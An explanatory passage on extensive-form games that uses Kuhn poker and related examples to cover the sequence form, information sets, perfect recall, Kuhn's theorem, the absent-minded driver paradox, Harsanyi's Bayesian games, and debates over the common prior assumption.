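For Kuhn poker, the program has 20 variables (13 for y and 7 for u), 13 inequalities and 7 equations. With thirteen cards it has 80 variables, compared with 67 million plans for Player 2. The program's size grows in proportion to the size of the tree. For games that are not zero-sum, each player needs a separate payoff matrix, and the result is a *linear complementarity problem*. This adds conditions that certain pairs of variables can't both be positive, but its size is still proportional to the size of the tree.

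Several people came up with the idea independently. I. V. Romanovskii published the result for zero-sum games in 1962, but according to von Stengel, English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. Reinhard Selten used sequences in 1988 for theoretical purposes. In 1992 Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo, who did not know of Romanovskii's work, used them for one player and kept complete plans for the other. Their program could have exponentially many inequalities, but their algorithm generated them only as needed, which was enough to solve the game in polynomial time. Von Stengel's 1996 version uses sequences for both players.

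The normal form can still be useful for computation. Farina describes a shortcut for *multiplicative weights*, a learning algorithm that keeps a weight on every plan and raises the weights of plans that do well. A mathematical device called a kernel lets this algorithm run on the reduced normal form without writing out the plans, and each round takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Farina adds that such shortcuts are rare.

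### Order and subgames

Averaging over chance keeps the expected payoff of every combination of plans, so it keeps the equilibria and, in a zero-sum game, the value. But it loses the order of events. Von Neumann's second step works because the order in which chance events occur makes no difference to players who have already chosen their plans. Games with different timing can therefore end up with the same table.

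The sequence form keeps the order of each player's own moves, but its matrix still combines chance probabilities with payoffs. The entry +1/3 in Kuhn poker is a payoff of 2 with probability 1/6, but it could equally be a payoff of 1 with probability 1/3, so the matrix alone doesn't determine how the cards are dealt.

Averaging chance away at the start also loses the *subgames*. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single node and doesn't cut through any information set, so one can analyse it as a game of its own. In Kuhn poker with both cards face up, each of the six deals starts a subgame. Each subgame has a table with three rows and four columns, so six tables with 72 entries in total are enough. In the normal form of the whole game, a plan must cover all six deals, so Player 1 has 3⁶ = 729 reduced plans, Player 2 has 4⁶ = 4,096, and the table has almost three million entries.

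Subgames also help to judge equilibria, as an example of von Stengel's shows. Player 1 first chooses L or R, and R ends the game. After L, Player 2 chooses l or r, and then Player 1 chooses S or T without having seen Player 2's move. The reduced normal form, with Player 1's payoff first, is:

| | l | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| L, then S | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |
| L, then T | 2, 0 | 5, 2 |

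In one equilibrium, Player 1 chooses R and Player 2 plans to play l. Player 1 would get at most 2 by switching to L, and Player 2 gets 4 whatever the plan. But the part of the tree after L is a subgame, and in its only equilibrium both players randomise and Player 1 expects 4. So if both players would act sensibly after L, Player 1 should choose L.

The sequence form allows the same doubtful equilibrium. When Player 1 never chooses L, the sequences "L, S" and "L, T" both have probability zero, so the equations for realisation plans do not restrict how Player 1 would continue after L.

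## How do information sets record what a player knows?

An extensive-form game tree records what a player knows by dividing that player's decision nodes into groups called information sets. The player can't tell apart the nodes within a set. Each node belongs to exactly one set, so the sets form a *partition* of the player's nodes. The tree holds no other record of what the player knows.

By definition, all the nodes in an information set must belong to the same player and have the same available moves. Otherwise, as Endriss (2024) points out in *Game Theory 2024*, a player could learn something from whose turn it is or which moves are allowed. For example, if the rules of Kuhn poker let Player 1 raise only when Player 2 held the Jack, a Player 1 with the Queen would know the opponent's card as soon as the dealer allowed or refused a raise.

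A strategy chooses one action for each information set, so information sets rule out strategies that act differently at nodes in the same set. In Kuhn poker, Player 1 has 12 decision nodes and would have 2¹² = 4,096 pure strategies if both cards were face up. Hiding the opponent's card leaves only the 64 that choose the same action at both nodes of every set.

### Building the sets from observations

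The definition allows almost any grouping of histories and doesn't specify where the groups come from. Kovařík and Lisý (2019), in *Problems with the EFG formalism*, build the groups from what the players observe. Each player keeps a log of everything they have seen and every move they have made. Two histories belong to the same information set if the player's log is identical in both.

In Kuhn poker, Player 1's log might contain "I have the Queen, I checked, the opponent bet". The log is the same after (QJ, check, bet) and (QK, check, bet), so these two histories share an information set. After (KJ, check, bet), the log starts with the King, so that history belongs to a different set.

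Kovařík and Lisý also describe players who keep no log and know only their latest observation. A chess player like this would need a referee to recite the whole game before every move. Any partition can arise this way, because the referee could announce the name of the current information set to the player whose turn it is. Logs can't produce every partition, because a player who keeps one never forgets anything. They also record what a player knows while someone else is moving, which the usual partition leaves out.

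### One deal, four games

Information sets determine whether a random event is public, private or completely hidden. All four versions of Kuhn poker below have the same tree and payoffs.

| Who sees the cards | Player 1's sets | Player 2's sets | Value to Player 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both players see both cards | 12 with one node each | 12 with one node each | 0 |
| Each player sees their own card | 6 with two nodes each | 6 with two nodes each | −1/18 |
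| Player 1 sees both cards, Player 2 sees neither | 12 with one node each | 2 with six nodes each | +1/3 |
| Nobody sees a card | 2 with six nodes each | 2 with six nodes each | 0 |

In the third version, Player 1 knows who has the higher card. Player 1 always bets with the higher card and bluffs one time in three with the lower one, and Player 2 calls two-thirds of bets. Player 1 then averages 5/3 with the higher card and −1 with the lower, or 1/3 overall.

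In the last version, calling a bet has an average payoff of 0 and folding loses 1, so nobody should ever fold. No decision can depend on the deal, so one could average the payoffs over the possible deals at the start without changing the analysis, as with the penalty kick.

### How likely is each node?

An information set contains the nodes that are possible, but it doesn't give their probabilities. Those come from Bayes' rule, which divides the reach probability of each node by the total for the set:

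belief in h = P(h) / Σ P(h′), summed over all histories h′ in the set.

Take Player 2 with a Queen. Before any betting, Player 1 is equally likely to have the Jack or the King. The betting changes this, because Player 1 plays the two cards differently. In equilibrium, Player 1 bets a King with some probability g and a Jack with probability g/3. If Player 1 bets, the two histories have reach probabilities of 1/6 × g/3 for the Jack and 1/6 × g for the King, so the Jack has probability 1/4. A check points the other way:

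| g | Probability of the Jack after a check | Probability of the Jack after a bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | undefined |
| 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

With g = 0, Player 1 never bets, so the reach probabilities after a bet are both zero and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Player 2 still needs a plan for responding to a bet, because if Player 2 always folded a Queen, Player 1 could gain by betting a Jack. Stricter versions of equilibrium, such as perfect Bayesian equilibrium, also require a belief at information sets that play never reaches.

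The nodes of an information set are not always equally likely, as the Monty Hall problem shows. Strass writes the problem as a game tree. Chance hides a car behind one of three doors, and a guest picks a door, say Door 1. The host then opens another door with a goat behind it, say Door 2, and the guest can stay with Door 1 or switch to Door 3.

The guest's information set now contains two histories, one with the car behind Door 1 and one with the car behind Door 3. If the car is behind Door 1, the host could have opened either of the other doors, and Strass has him choose at random. This history has reach probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the car is behind Door 3, the host had to open Door 2, so the reach probability is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The car is therefore twice as likely to be behind Door 3, so the guest should switch.

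Whether switching helps depends on the host's habits as well as on the information set. If he opened Door 2 whenever he could, both histories would have reach probability 1/3, and switching would make no difference.

### Perfect recall

Perfect recall covers what players once knew as well as their own earlier moves. For the formal definition, let Xᵢ(h) be the list of information sets at which player i has moved on the way to h, in order, together with the move made at each. Player i has perfect recall if

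Xᵢ(h) = Xᵢ(h′) whenever h and h′ are in the same information set of player i.

In Kuhn poker, when Player 1 holds the Queen and faces a bet, the list of Player 1's earlier information sets and actions is "first turn with the Queen, check" at both nodes in the information set. Suppose instead that Player 1 puts the card face down after the first turn and forgets what it was. The three information sets for the second turn then merge into one with six nodes. The lists at these nodes begin with three different information sets, so Player 1 no longer has perfect recall.

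A player can forget their own moves or forget what they knew, and these are separate failures. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds a third, losing track of time. A player is *absentminded* if two nodes on the same path lie in the same information set, so the player can't tell whether they have been there before.

Game theorists sometimes model players who forget what they knew earlier. Two bridge partners share a goal, so theorists can treat them as a single player who "forgets" one partner's hand whenever the other has to act. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the examples of poker programs, which solve a smaller game that leaves out some earlier details, and an AI system that screens blood donors and has to delete the medical data of everyone it rejects.

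### Kuhn's theorem

In Kuhn poker, a mixed strategy for Player 2 needs 64 probabilities, one for each complete plan, while a behaviour strategy needs only six, so it would be surprising if the two were equally powerful.

Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behaviour strategies are equivalent for a player with perfect recall. For every mixed strategy there is a behaviour strategy that reaches each leaf with the same probability, whatever the other players do, and for every behaviour strategy there is a mixed strategy that does the same.

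Part of the reason is that a mixed strategy can link decisions that never occur in the same play. Player 2 could roll one die before the deal and, on a 1 or a 2, plan both to bluff with a Jack and to call with a Queen. Player 2 could instead roll the die only when the decision comes up. The first method links the bluff to the call, but Player 2 never holds both cards in one hand, so nobody could tell the two methods apart.

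Decisions that do occur in the same play need more care, and here the proof uses conditional probabilities. Suppose a player uses the mixed strategy π. Let P(X) be the probability that a plan drawn from π includes all the moves in the list X. These probabilities form a realisation plan, and the same division as in the sequence form gives the behaviour strategy. At an information set whose list is X, it chooses move m with probability

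P(X and then m) / P(X).

On a path where the player makes the moves m₁, m₂ and m₃, the behaviour strategy gives

P(m₁) × P(m₁, m₂)/P(m₁) × P(m₁, m₂, m₃)/P(m₁, m₂) = P(m₁, m₂, m₃).

Everything cancels except the last term, which is the probability under the mixed strategy. Chance and the other players contribute the same factors in both cases, so every leaf keeps its probability.

A behaviour strategy must use the same probabilities at every node of an information set. In the proof, each probability is a fraction that depends on the player's list X, so the proof needs perfect recall, which means that all nodes in the set share one list.

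Converting a behaviour strategy into a mixed strategy is easier. The player makes all the random choices in advance, one for each information set. The result is a complete plan, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices. This works as long as no play of the game reaches the same information set twice. On a second visit, a player following the plan would have to repeat the first choice, while a player using the behaviour strategy would choose again at random.

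According to *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), Kuhn also showed that the two kinds of strategy stop being equivalent without perfect recall. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends the theorem to players who don't know about all the moves that exist, as long as nobody can make a move without being aware of it.

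### What forgetting changes

Endriss gives an example in which Ann chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and then chooses left or right again. She wins if the two choices match. A mixed strategy can make her play left twice half the time and right twice the other half, so she always wins and her choice is still unpredictable. No behaviour strategy can do both. If she tosses a coin at each turn, her choices match only half the time.

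Ann doesn't need to be unpredictable in this game, since she could play left twice. But suppose an opponent guesses "left" or "right" without seeing her choices, and Ann wins only if her choices match and the guess is wrong. With the mixed strategy she wins half the time. With behaviour strategies she can guarantee only 1/4, by tossing a coin at each turn. Yet no fixed way of guessing can keep her chances below 1/2, because she could play left twice or right twice, whichever side the opponent guesses less often. In an equilibrium, the 1/4 and the 1/2 would have to be equal, so this game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

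Whether Ann may use the mixed strategy depends on what the game is meant to describe. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) objects that mixed strategies assume memory. If Ann drew the plan "left twice" and remembers it at her second turn, she also knows what she did at her first. But if "Ann" is really two team-mates who can toss a coin together before the game but can't talk afterwards, the mixed strategy is reasonable.

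With absentmindedness, the advantage can go the other way. In *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen describe a one-player game with no chance moves. The player chooses left or right three times, and all seven decision nodes lie in one information set, so the player never knows which of the three choices they are making. The player loses 2 for choosing left every time, 1 for choosing right every time, and nothing otherwise. A player who remembered earlier choices would go left, then right, and lose nothing.

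The forgetful player has only two pure strategies, which are always left (−2) and always right (−1). A mixed strategy just picks one of these in advance, so it can't do better than −1 on average. A behaviour strategy randomises anew each time. If p is the probability of going left, the expected payoff is

−2p³ − (1 − p)³.

The derivative is zero when (1 − p)² = 2p², which means 1 − p = √2 × p and p = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The payoff is then 4√2 − 6, or about −0.34.

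The best probability is irrational. But in a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the value is rational if the payoffs and chance probabilities are, because the linear program for such a game has a rational solution. Since no program could print an irrational optimum as an exact fraction, Hansen and colleagues ask whether some strategy reaches a given payoff, which is a hard problem.

The formula contains a cube because the player visits the same information set three times. Without absentmindedness, a player with no opponents never gains by randomising, as John Isbell showed in 1957. The expected payoff is then linear in the probabilities at each set, so the player can move all the probability to the best action, one set at a time, without lowering the expected payoff.

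### The absent-minded driver

The best-known game of this kind comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver in a bar is planning the trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and going past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look the same, and the driver won't remember whether they have already passed one.

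If the driver can't randomise, the best plan is never to exit, which is worth 1. But a driver following this plan who reaches an intersection would think it equally likely that it is the first or the second. Exiting now would be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, so the driver would want to change the plan, even though they knew from the start that they would reach an intersection. A driver who planned to exit would know this must be the first intersection, and would want to continue.

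Randomising helps, but it doesn't settle the matter. If the driver continues with probability q at each intersection, the plan is worth

q² + 4q(1 − q) = 4q − 3q².

This is highest at q = 2/3, so the driver should exit one time in three, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

At an intersection, the driver also has to consider where they are. A driver who follows this plan reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so a fraction 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of all visits are to the first one. If the driver could now choose a new q for this intersection and any later one, the expected payoff would be

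3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q),

which is highest at q = 1/3. The driver would want to exit two times in three instead of one. The only plan that survives this kind of review is to exit with probability 5/9, but from the bar it is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view, the driver controls only the current action and must take the behaviour at the other intersection as given. Suppose the driver will exit there with probability 1/3. Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. Since both actions are equally good, the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

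Others reached 1/3 by different routes, which Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) review in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*:

- Itzhak Gilboa splits the driver into two agents, each of whom acts at one intersection without knowing which.
- Pierpaolo Battigalli lets the driver change the current action, but not what happens later at an intersection that the plan already reaches.
- Joseph Halpern assumes that any rethinking happens at the first intersection.

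Piccione and Rubinstein are not convinced that any of these is the single correct answer. Gilboa's game, for example, has a second equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, and its expected payoff of 2 is higher than any plan made in the bar can achieve. They also question Halpern's argument that a driver can take wanting to change plans as a sign that he is at the first intersection. They ask why he shouldn't also learn something from not wanting to change.

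They report that Barton Lipman describes the assumption behind 5/9, which is that the new choice also applies at any later intersection. They say the normative rule is to follow the plan made in the bar, but they have no firm view on how to resolve the conflict at the intersection.

The belief of 3/5 is also open to question. Bayes' rule normally divides the probability of one node by the total for the set, but here the total is 1 + 2/3, which exceeds 1 because one trip can visit both nodes. Piccione and Rubinstein count visits, as above, but they also consider splitting the probability of each complete trip equally among its visits to the set.

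The two rules give different probabilities in a game where chance tosses a fair coin and the player visits an information set once after heads and twice after tails. Counting visits gives heads a probability of 1/3 at each visit, while dividing each trip's probability among its visits gives 1/2. A player who believes 1/2 would accept a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If someone offers this bet at every visit, the player wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half.

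Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, argue that a belief rule has to match a theory of what a choice affects. Counting visits goes with *causal decision theory*, in which a choice now changes nothing at other visits, as Aumann and colleagues reason. Keeping the original probabilities of whole trips goes with *evidential decision theory*, in which a choice now means making the same choice at every visit. The driver then does the same calculation at the intersection as in the bar. With either pairing, a player who starts with the best plan has no reason to change it during play, although the same may be true of other plans. Without absentmindedness, the two rules and the two theories give the same results, so the dispute doesn't arise in poker.

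Wei Dai, in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver needs a belief about the current intersection. The driver could work out the best plan again, as if still in the bar, and follow it. This gives a 1/3 probability of exiting. The method also works if the driver can't randomise, in which case the best plan is to keep going. The approach of Aumann and colleagues has no solution in that case, because each action is best only if the driver takes the other one at the other intersection.

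## Can the chance player stand for unknown facts about the players?

In the games so far, the chance player stood for something random, such as a shuffle, a roll of dice or a shot at goal. But players are often unsure about facts that aren't random. A shopkeeper may not know what a competitor pays for its goods, and a negotiator may not know how badly the other side needs a deal. In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed that the chance player can represent these facts too. In his model, the game begins with an imaginary lottery that decides what each player is like, and each player sees only their own result.

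### Beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists say that players have *imperfect* information when they don't know some of the earlier moves, as in poker, and *incomplete* information when they don't know the rules of the game, including the other players' payoffs. For example, two shopkeepers who don't know each other's costs have incomplete information. A game tree can't show this directly, because everyone is supposed to know the payoffs at its leaves.

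Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed the slow progress on such games to an infinite regress of beliefs. If two players don't know each other's payoffs, Player 1's choice depends on what Player 1 believes about Player 2's payoffs. It also depends on what Player 1 thinks Player 2 believes about Player 1's payoffs, since that affects what Player 2 will do, and so on. Each higher level is a probability distribution over the possible distributions one level down. Aumann had shown how to define these distributions properly, but Harsanyi thought any model built on them would be extremely cumbersome.

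Players can also be unsure which strategies the others have, or what a strategy's physical results will be. Harsanyi reduced both kinds of uncertainty to uncertainty about payoffs. For example, if an army doesn't know whether the enemy has heavy guns, the model can let the enemy choose to "fire" them in either case, but make the enemy's payoff for doing so without guns so low that it would never choose to.

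### A lottery over types

Harsanyi replaced the original game with one that starts with a chance move:

1. A player's *type* contains everything the player knows privately. This includes their own payoffs and their beliefs about the other players.
2. The chance player draws a type for every player at once, from a joint distribution R* that everybody knows.
3. Each player learns their own type and nothing about the others' types. The rest of the game then proceeds as before.

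In the new game, all the players know the rules and are unsure only about how a chance move came out. The information is therefore complete but imperfect, as in poker, and the usual tools apply. Harsanyi called this a *Bayesian game*. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), he showed that its Nash equilibria correspond exactly to what he called Bayesian equilibria of the original game.

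One of his examples is a price war between two firms, which needs four chance events. Two set each firm's costs and finances, and the other two set how much each firm finds out about its rival. Each firm sees the two results that concern itself.

The new game is equivalent to the old one if each player has the same beliefs in both, that is, if

Rᵢ(others' types | own type) = R*(others' types | own type)

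for every player i. The left side is what the player actually believes, and the right side is the conditional probability from the lottery. Harsanyi's argument is that someone who puts the odds at one in four will act the same way whether that number comes from a known lottery or from their own judgement.

### Stripped-down poker, with and without cards

*Stripped-down poker*, a tutorial for the Gambit software package, uses a classroom game that Reiley and colleagues published in 2008. Alice and Bob each put in $1. Alice draws a King or a Queen with equal probability, and Bob doesn't see the card. Alice can fold, which gives Bob the pot, or bet another $1. If she bets, Bob can fold or call with another $1. If he calls, Alice wins with a King and loses with a Queen. The tree has one chance node, two nodes for Alice in separate information sets, and two for Bob in a single set.

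The equilibrium has the same numbers as in the version of Kuhn poker where only Player 1 sees the cards. Alice always bets with a King, which earns her 5/3 on average, and bluffs with a Queen one time in three. Bob calls two bets out of three, and Alice averages 1/3 overall. A quarter of all bets are bluffs, so Bob does equally well by calling or folding. Betting with a Queen gives Alice 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1, the same as folding.

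Now suppose Alice and Bob arm-wrestle for the same stakes. Alice is either strong enough to beat Bob or too weak, and she knows which. Bob doesn't know, but he thinks she is strong with probability q. Alice's strength wasn't dealt to her like a card, but Harsanyi's method still gives the poker tree, with "King" changed to "strong", "Queen" to "weak", and the probabilities on the chance branches to q and 1 − q.

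A strong Alice always bets. If a weak Alice bets with probability b, Bob is indifferent when one bet in four comes from a weak Alice:

(1 − q)b / (q + (1 − q)b) = 1/4, which gives b = q / (3(1 − q)).

| Bob's belief q that Alice is strong | Weak Alice bets | Bob calls | Alice's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 1/9 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
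| 9/10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bob's calling rate stays at 2/3 in the first three rows because that rate makes a weak Alice indifferent, and her payoffs don't depend on q. The formula for b reaches 1 at q = 3/4. Above that, a weak Alice always bets, but still too few of the bets are bluffs, so Bob always folds.

In the card game, q describes the deck, and both players can count the Kings, but in the arm-wrestling match it describes Bob's opinion of Alice's strength. Alice already knows whether she is strong, so it doesn't matter how common strong people are or how common she thinks they are. She needs to know what Bob thinks. Suppose she assumes he believes 1/2 and bluffs one time in three, when he actually believes 1/4. Then Bob expects half of all bets to be bluffs, and if he knows how often she bluffs, he will call every time. If instead he overrates her and believes 9/10, a weak Alice can win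 his dollar every time by bluffing. Harsanyi discussed how to exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs in the second part of his paper.

### Before and after learning one's type

Suppose Bob offers Alice a third of a dollar to call off the card game. Before the deal this is a fair offer, because the game is worth 1/3 to her on average. After the deal, Alice will refuse if she has a King, since the game is then worth 5/3 to her, and accept if she has a Queen, so Bob would be paying her exactly when he was about to win.

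In the arm-wrestling match, there was no time before Alice knew her strength, and the 1/3 is an average over the real Alice and one who doesn't exist. Harsanyi acknowledged that his model is unrealistic in this way, since it implies that each player exists for a moment, however short, without knowing their own type.

The feature causes no problem when a player is only choosing a best reply. Alice's average payoff is q times her payoff when strong plus (1 − q) times her payoff when weak, and her choice in one case doesn't affect her payoff in the other. So a plan with the highest average payoff is also best for each type, except perhaps types with probability zero.

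It can matter when players make binding agreements, as in Bob's offer. The normal form of a Bayesian game gives only payoffs averaged over types, as if everyone committed to a complete plan before the lottery. Harsanyi called this "immediate commitment" and argued that Bayesian games involve "delayed commitment", since real players commit only once they know their types. In the second part of his paper, he used a bargaining example to show that the normal form can misrepresent such a game. He preferred a *semi-normal form*, which keeps the complete plans but lists a separate expected payoff for each type.

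Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi that every type could instead be a separate player. The arm-wrestling match then has three players: strong Alice, weak Alice and Bob. All three choose their strategies, a lottery picks which Alice takes part, and the other Alice gets 0. Every player knows their own type, but the model now includes a player who may never have existed. Strong Alice's expected payoff is multiplied by q, the probability that she takes part, but multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change that player's best choice.

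### Does everyone have to start from the same odds?

Harsanyi's lottery has a single distribution, called the *common prior*, which everyone knows. This is a weak assumption in the arm-wrestling match, because Bob has only one type. Alice has nothing to guess, so the chance node can simply use Bob's beliefs. The assumption becomes demanding when both players have private information.

Suppose Alice doesn't know what Bob thinks of her. A nervous Bob believes she is strong with probability 9/10, and a calm Bob with probability 1/2. Bob now has two types that differ only in what they believe. The following lottery would produce these beliefs:

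| | Nervous Bob | Calm Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong Alice | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Weak Alice | 0.05 | 0.25 |

For example, a nervous Bob thinks Alice is strong with probability 0.45/0.50, or 9/10. A strong Alice thinks Bob is nervous with probability 0.45/0.70, or 9/14, and a weak Alice with probability 0.05/0.30, or 1/6. Beliefs about beliefs follow from the same four numbers in the table, which is how Harsanyi's method gets rid of the regress. A calm Bob thinks Alice is equally likely to put the chance that he is nervous at 9/14 or 1/6.

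Strong Alice expects a nervous Bob more often than weak Alice does, which makes sense if Bob is nervous because he has heard something about her. But if Bob is just a nervous person, Alice might think both Bobs equally likely whether she is strong or weak. Then no lottery fits the players' beliefs. Alice's beliefs would require the two numbers in each row to be equal, and calm Bob's belief would require the two numbers in the right-hand column to be equal. All four numbers would then be equal, so nervous Bob would have to believe that Alice is strong with probability 1/2, which he does not.

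Harsanyi called games like this inconsistent. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), he proved that if a suitable lottery exists, it is essentially unique. He argued for using a consistent model unless there is a special reason not to, but he also extended the theory to inconsistent games. Selten's version can handle them too, since each type can calculate with its own beliefs.

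The usual defence of the common prior is that rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities, so any difference in beliefs must come from a difference in information. Game theorists call this the *Harsanyi doctrine*. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept this doctrine when they let people's preferences differ freely. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which most of them use, both utilities and probabilities can differ from person to person.

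A common argument for assuming a common prior is that without one a model could explain anything, because one could always choose beliefs to fit. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, replies that one could also choose preferences to fit. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, which studies models without the assumption, also denies that anything can happen in them.

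The assumption does rule out certain bets. Take the case in which Alice thinks the two Bobs equally likely whatever her own strength, and suppose they make a side bet that pays Alice these amounts, with Bob paying or receiving the same:

| | Nervous Bob | Calm Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong Alice | −1 | +2 |
| Weak Alice | +4 | −3 |

Both types of Alice expect to gain 0.50, and so do both types of Bob. Nervous Bob, for example, expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.50. With a common prior this couldn't happen, because Alice's average gain over the whole lottery would equal Bob's average loss. Theorists have also proved a converse: if there is no bet that all types would expect to gain from, a common prior exists. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) uses such conditions on the players' present beliefs to make sense of the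 assumption even if there was never a lottery.

People bet against each other, and they trade shares because they disagree about what the shares are worth. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior, and each knows the other's probability for an event, knows that the other knows it, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal. Hédoin takes the trade in financial assets as evidence against the common prior assumption. If the traders shared a prior, each would learn from the other's willingness to trade, and the trade would fall through.

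Hanson (2006) defends something close to a common prior. He argues that if two Bayesians agree closely enough on how each of them came by their starting beliefs, those beliefs can't differ. If nervous Bob accepts that his nerves are an accident of temperament and have nothing to do with Alice's strength, he will find it hard to justify sticking to 9/10.

### A prior over one's own choices

In 1987, Aumann gave the common prior a much larger role by letting it cover what the players do as well as what they are like. His result concerns *correlated equilibrium*, which one can picture as a chance player who gives private advice. In Hédoin's example, two people can each be cautious or bold. If both are cautious, each gets 4. If only one is bold, the bold player gets 5 and the cautious one gets 1. If both are bold, each gets 0.

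Suppose a chance move picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player is cautious, with probability 1/3 each, and tells each player only their own action. A player told to be bold knows that the other will be cautious, so being bold pays 5 and being cautious pays 4. A player told to be cautious thinks the other is equally likely to be bold or cautious, and gets 2.5 on average from either action. So neither player gains by ignoring the advice. The average payoff is 10/3 each, compared with 2.5 in the game's ordinary mixed-strategy equilibrium, where each player tosses a coin.

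Aumann showed that players who maximise their expected payoffs and share a prior over everything, including everyone's choices, behave as if they had an adviser like this. Faruk Gul objected in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998). If the prior describes a time before the players had any private information, Gul saw no reason in Bayesian reasoning for them all to hold the same one, and he found it odd for players to assign probabilities to their own actions. If there was no such time, the prior is only a notational device for recording what the players believe now, and it is unclear what it would mean to assume that they share one.

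In his reply, Aumann said that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, like many of the situations that axioms refer to. He proved that a common prior follows if players with the same information always assign the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Hédoin finds this circular, because the first condition is already the Harsanyi doctrine. The objection seems right as far as the proof goes. The proof does make the doctrine independent of whether the lottery ever took place, but it gives sceptics no new reason to accept the doctrine.

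Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, questioned the search for equilibria. If probabilities are personal, a player can form an opinion about what the opponent will do and choose the best response. If Bob has watched Alice play cards and thinks she bluffs with half her Queens, he should always call, because calling loses him 2/3 on average and folding loses 1. Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this approach ignores the useful information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. A rational Alice would notice that Bob always calls and stop bluffing.

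### When nobody knows the odds

All of these authors give the players probabilities of some kind, but another tradition leaves probabilities out. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald modelled decisions under uncertainty as a zero-sum game between the decision-maker and Nature, in which Nature picks whatever is worst for the decision-maker. Unlike the chance player described so far, this Nature has no fixed probabilities, and it has a payoff, the opposite of the decision-maker's.

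Bob's position after Alice has bet makes a small example:

| | Alice is strong | Alice is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob calls | −2 | +2 |
| Bob folds | −1 | −1 |

Against Wald's Nature, Bob should fold, because he never loses more than 1 by folding and can lose 2 by calling. Randomising doesn't help, since any chance of calling makes his worst case worse than −1. But if the odds are known, always folding loses more than he needs to. In the card game with equal odds, if Alice knows that Bob always folds, she will always bet, so he loses 1 on every hand instead of an average of 1/3.

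If Nature is treated as an adversary, it also matters which player it opposes. In a zero-sum game, Nature would make Alice strong to oppose Bob and weak to oppose her, so a single chance node can't oppose both players.

LaValle (2020), in *Introducing nature*, describes a zero-sum game in which Nature chooses which of two payoff tables the players are using. If they know the probabilities, they can average the tables and play the averaged game. If they don't, LaValle suggests using worst-case *regret*, the difference between what a player gets and the most they could have got if they had known Nature's choice. Bob's regret is 1 if he calls a strong Alice and 3 if he folds to a weak one, so calling has the smaller worst-case regret. If he can randomise, he does best to call three times in four, which keeps his expected regret at 3/4 whether Alice is strong or weak.

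The same tree therefore gives different advice depending on what the node at its root represents:

| What decides whether Alice is strong | Bob's response to a bet | Weak Alice's best strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A deal with equal odds | call 2/3 of the time | bet 1/3 of the time |
| A type, which Bob thinks is strong with probability 9/10 | always fold | always bet |
| A Nature hostile to Bob | always fold | always bet |
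| Unknown odds, with Bob minimising his worst regret | call 3/4 of the time | never bet |

The mathematician John Milnor compared several such rules in the early 1950s, in *Games Against Nature*. He listed properties that a sensible rule might be expected to have, and found that every rule he considered lacked at least one of them. Bob's table can show how this happens, if he has to choose between pure actions:

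- Treating all possibilities as equally likely tells Bob to call. But if he splits "strong" into four kinds of strong, such as four different wrestling techniques, the rule gives a weak Alice only one chance in five and tells him to fold.
- Wald's rule tells Bob to fold. But suppose a friend promises him $2 if Alice turns out to be strong, whether he calls or folds. His worst case is now 0 if he calls and −1 if he folds, so the rule tells him to call, even though the gift has nothing to do with his choice.
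- Minimising the worst regret tells Bob to call. But if he gets a third option that pays +3 against a strong Alice and −3 against a weak one, the worst regrets become 5 for calling, 4 for folding and 5 for the new option. The rule now tells him to fold, because of an option he doesn't take.

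## How do game-solving algorithms handle chance?

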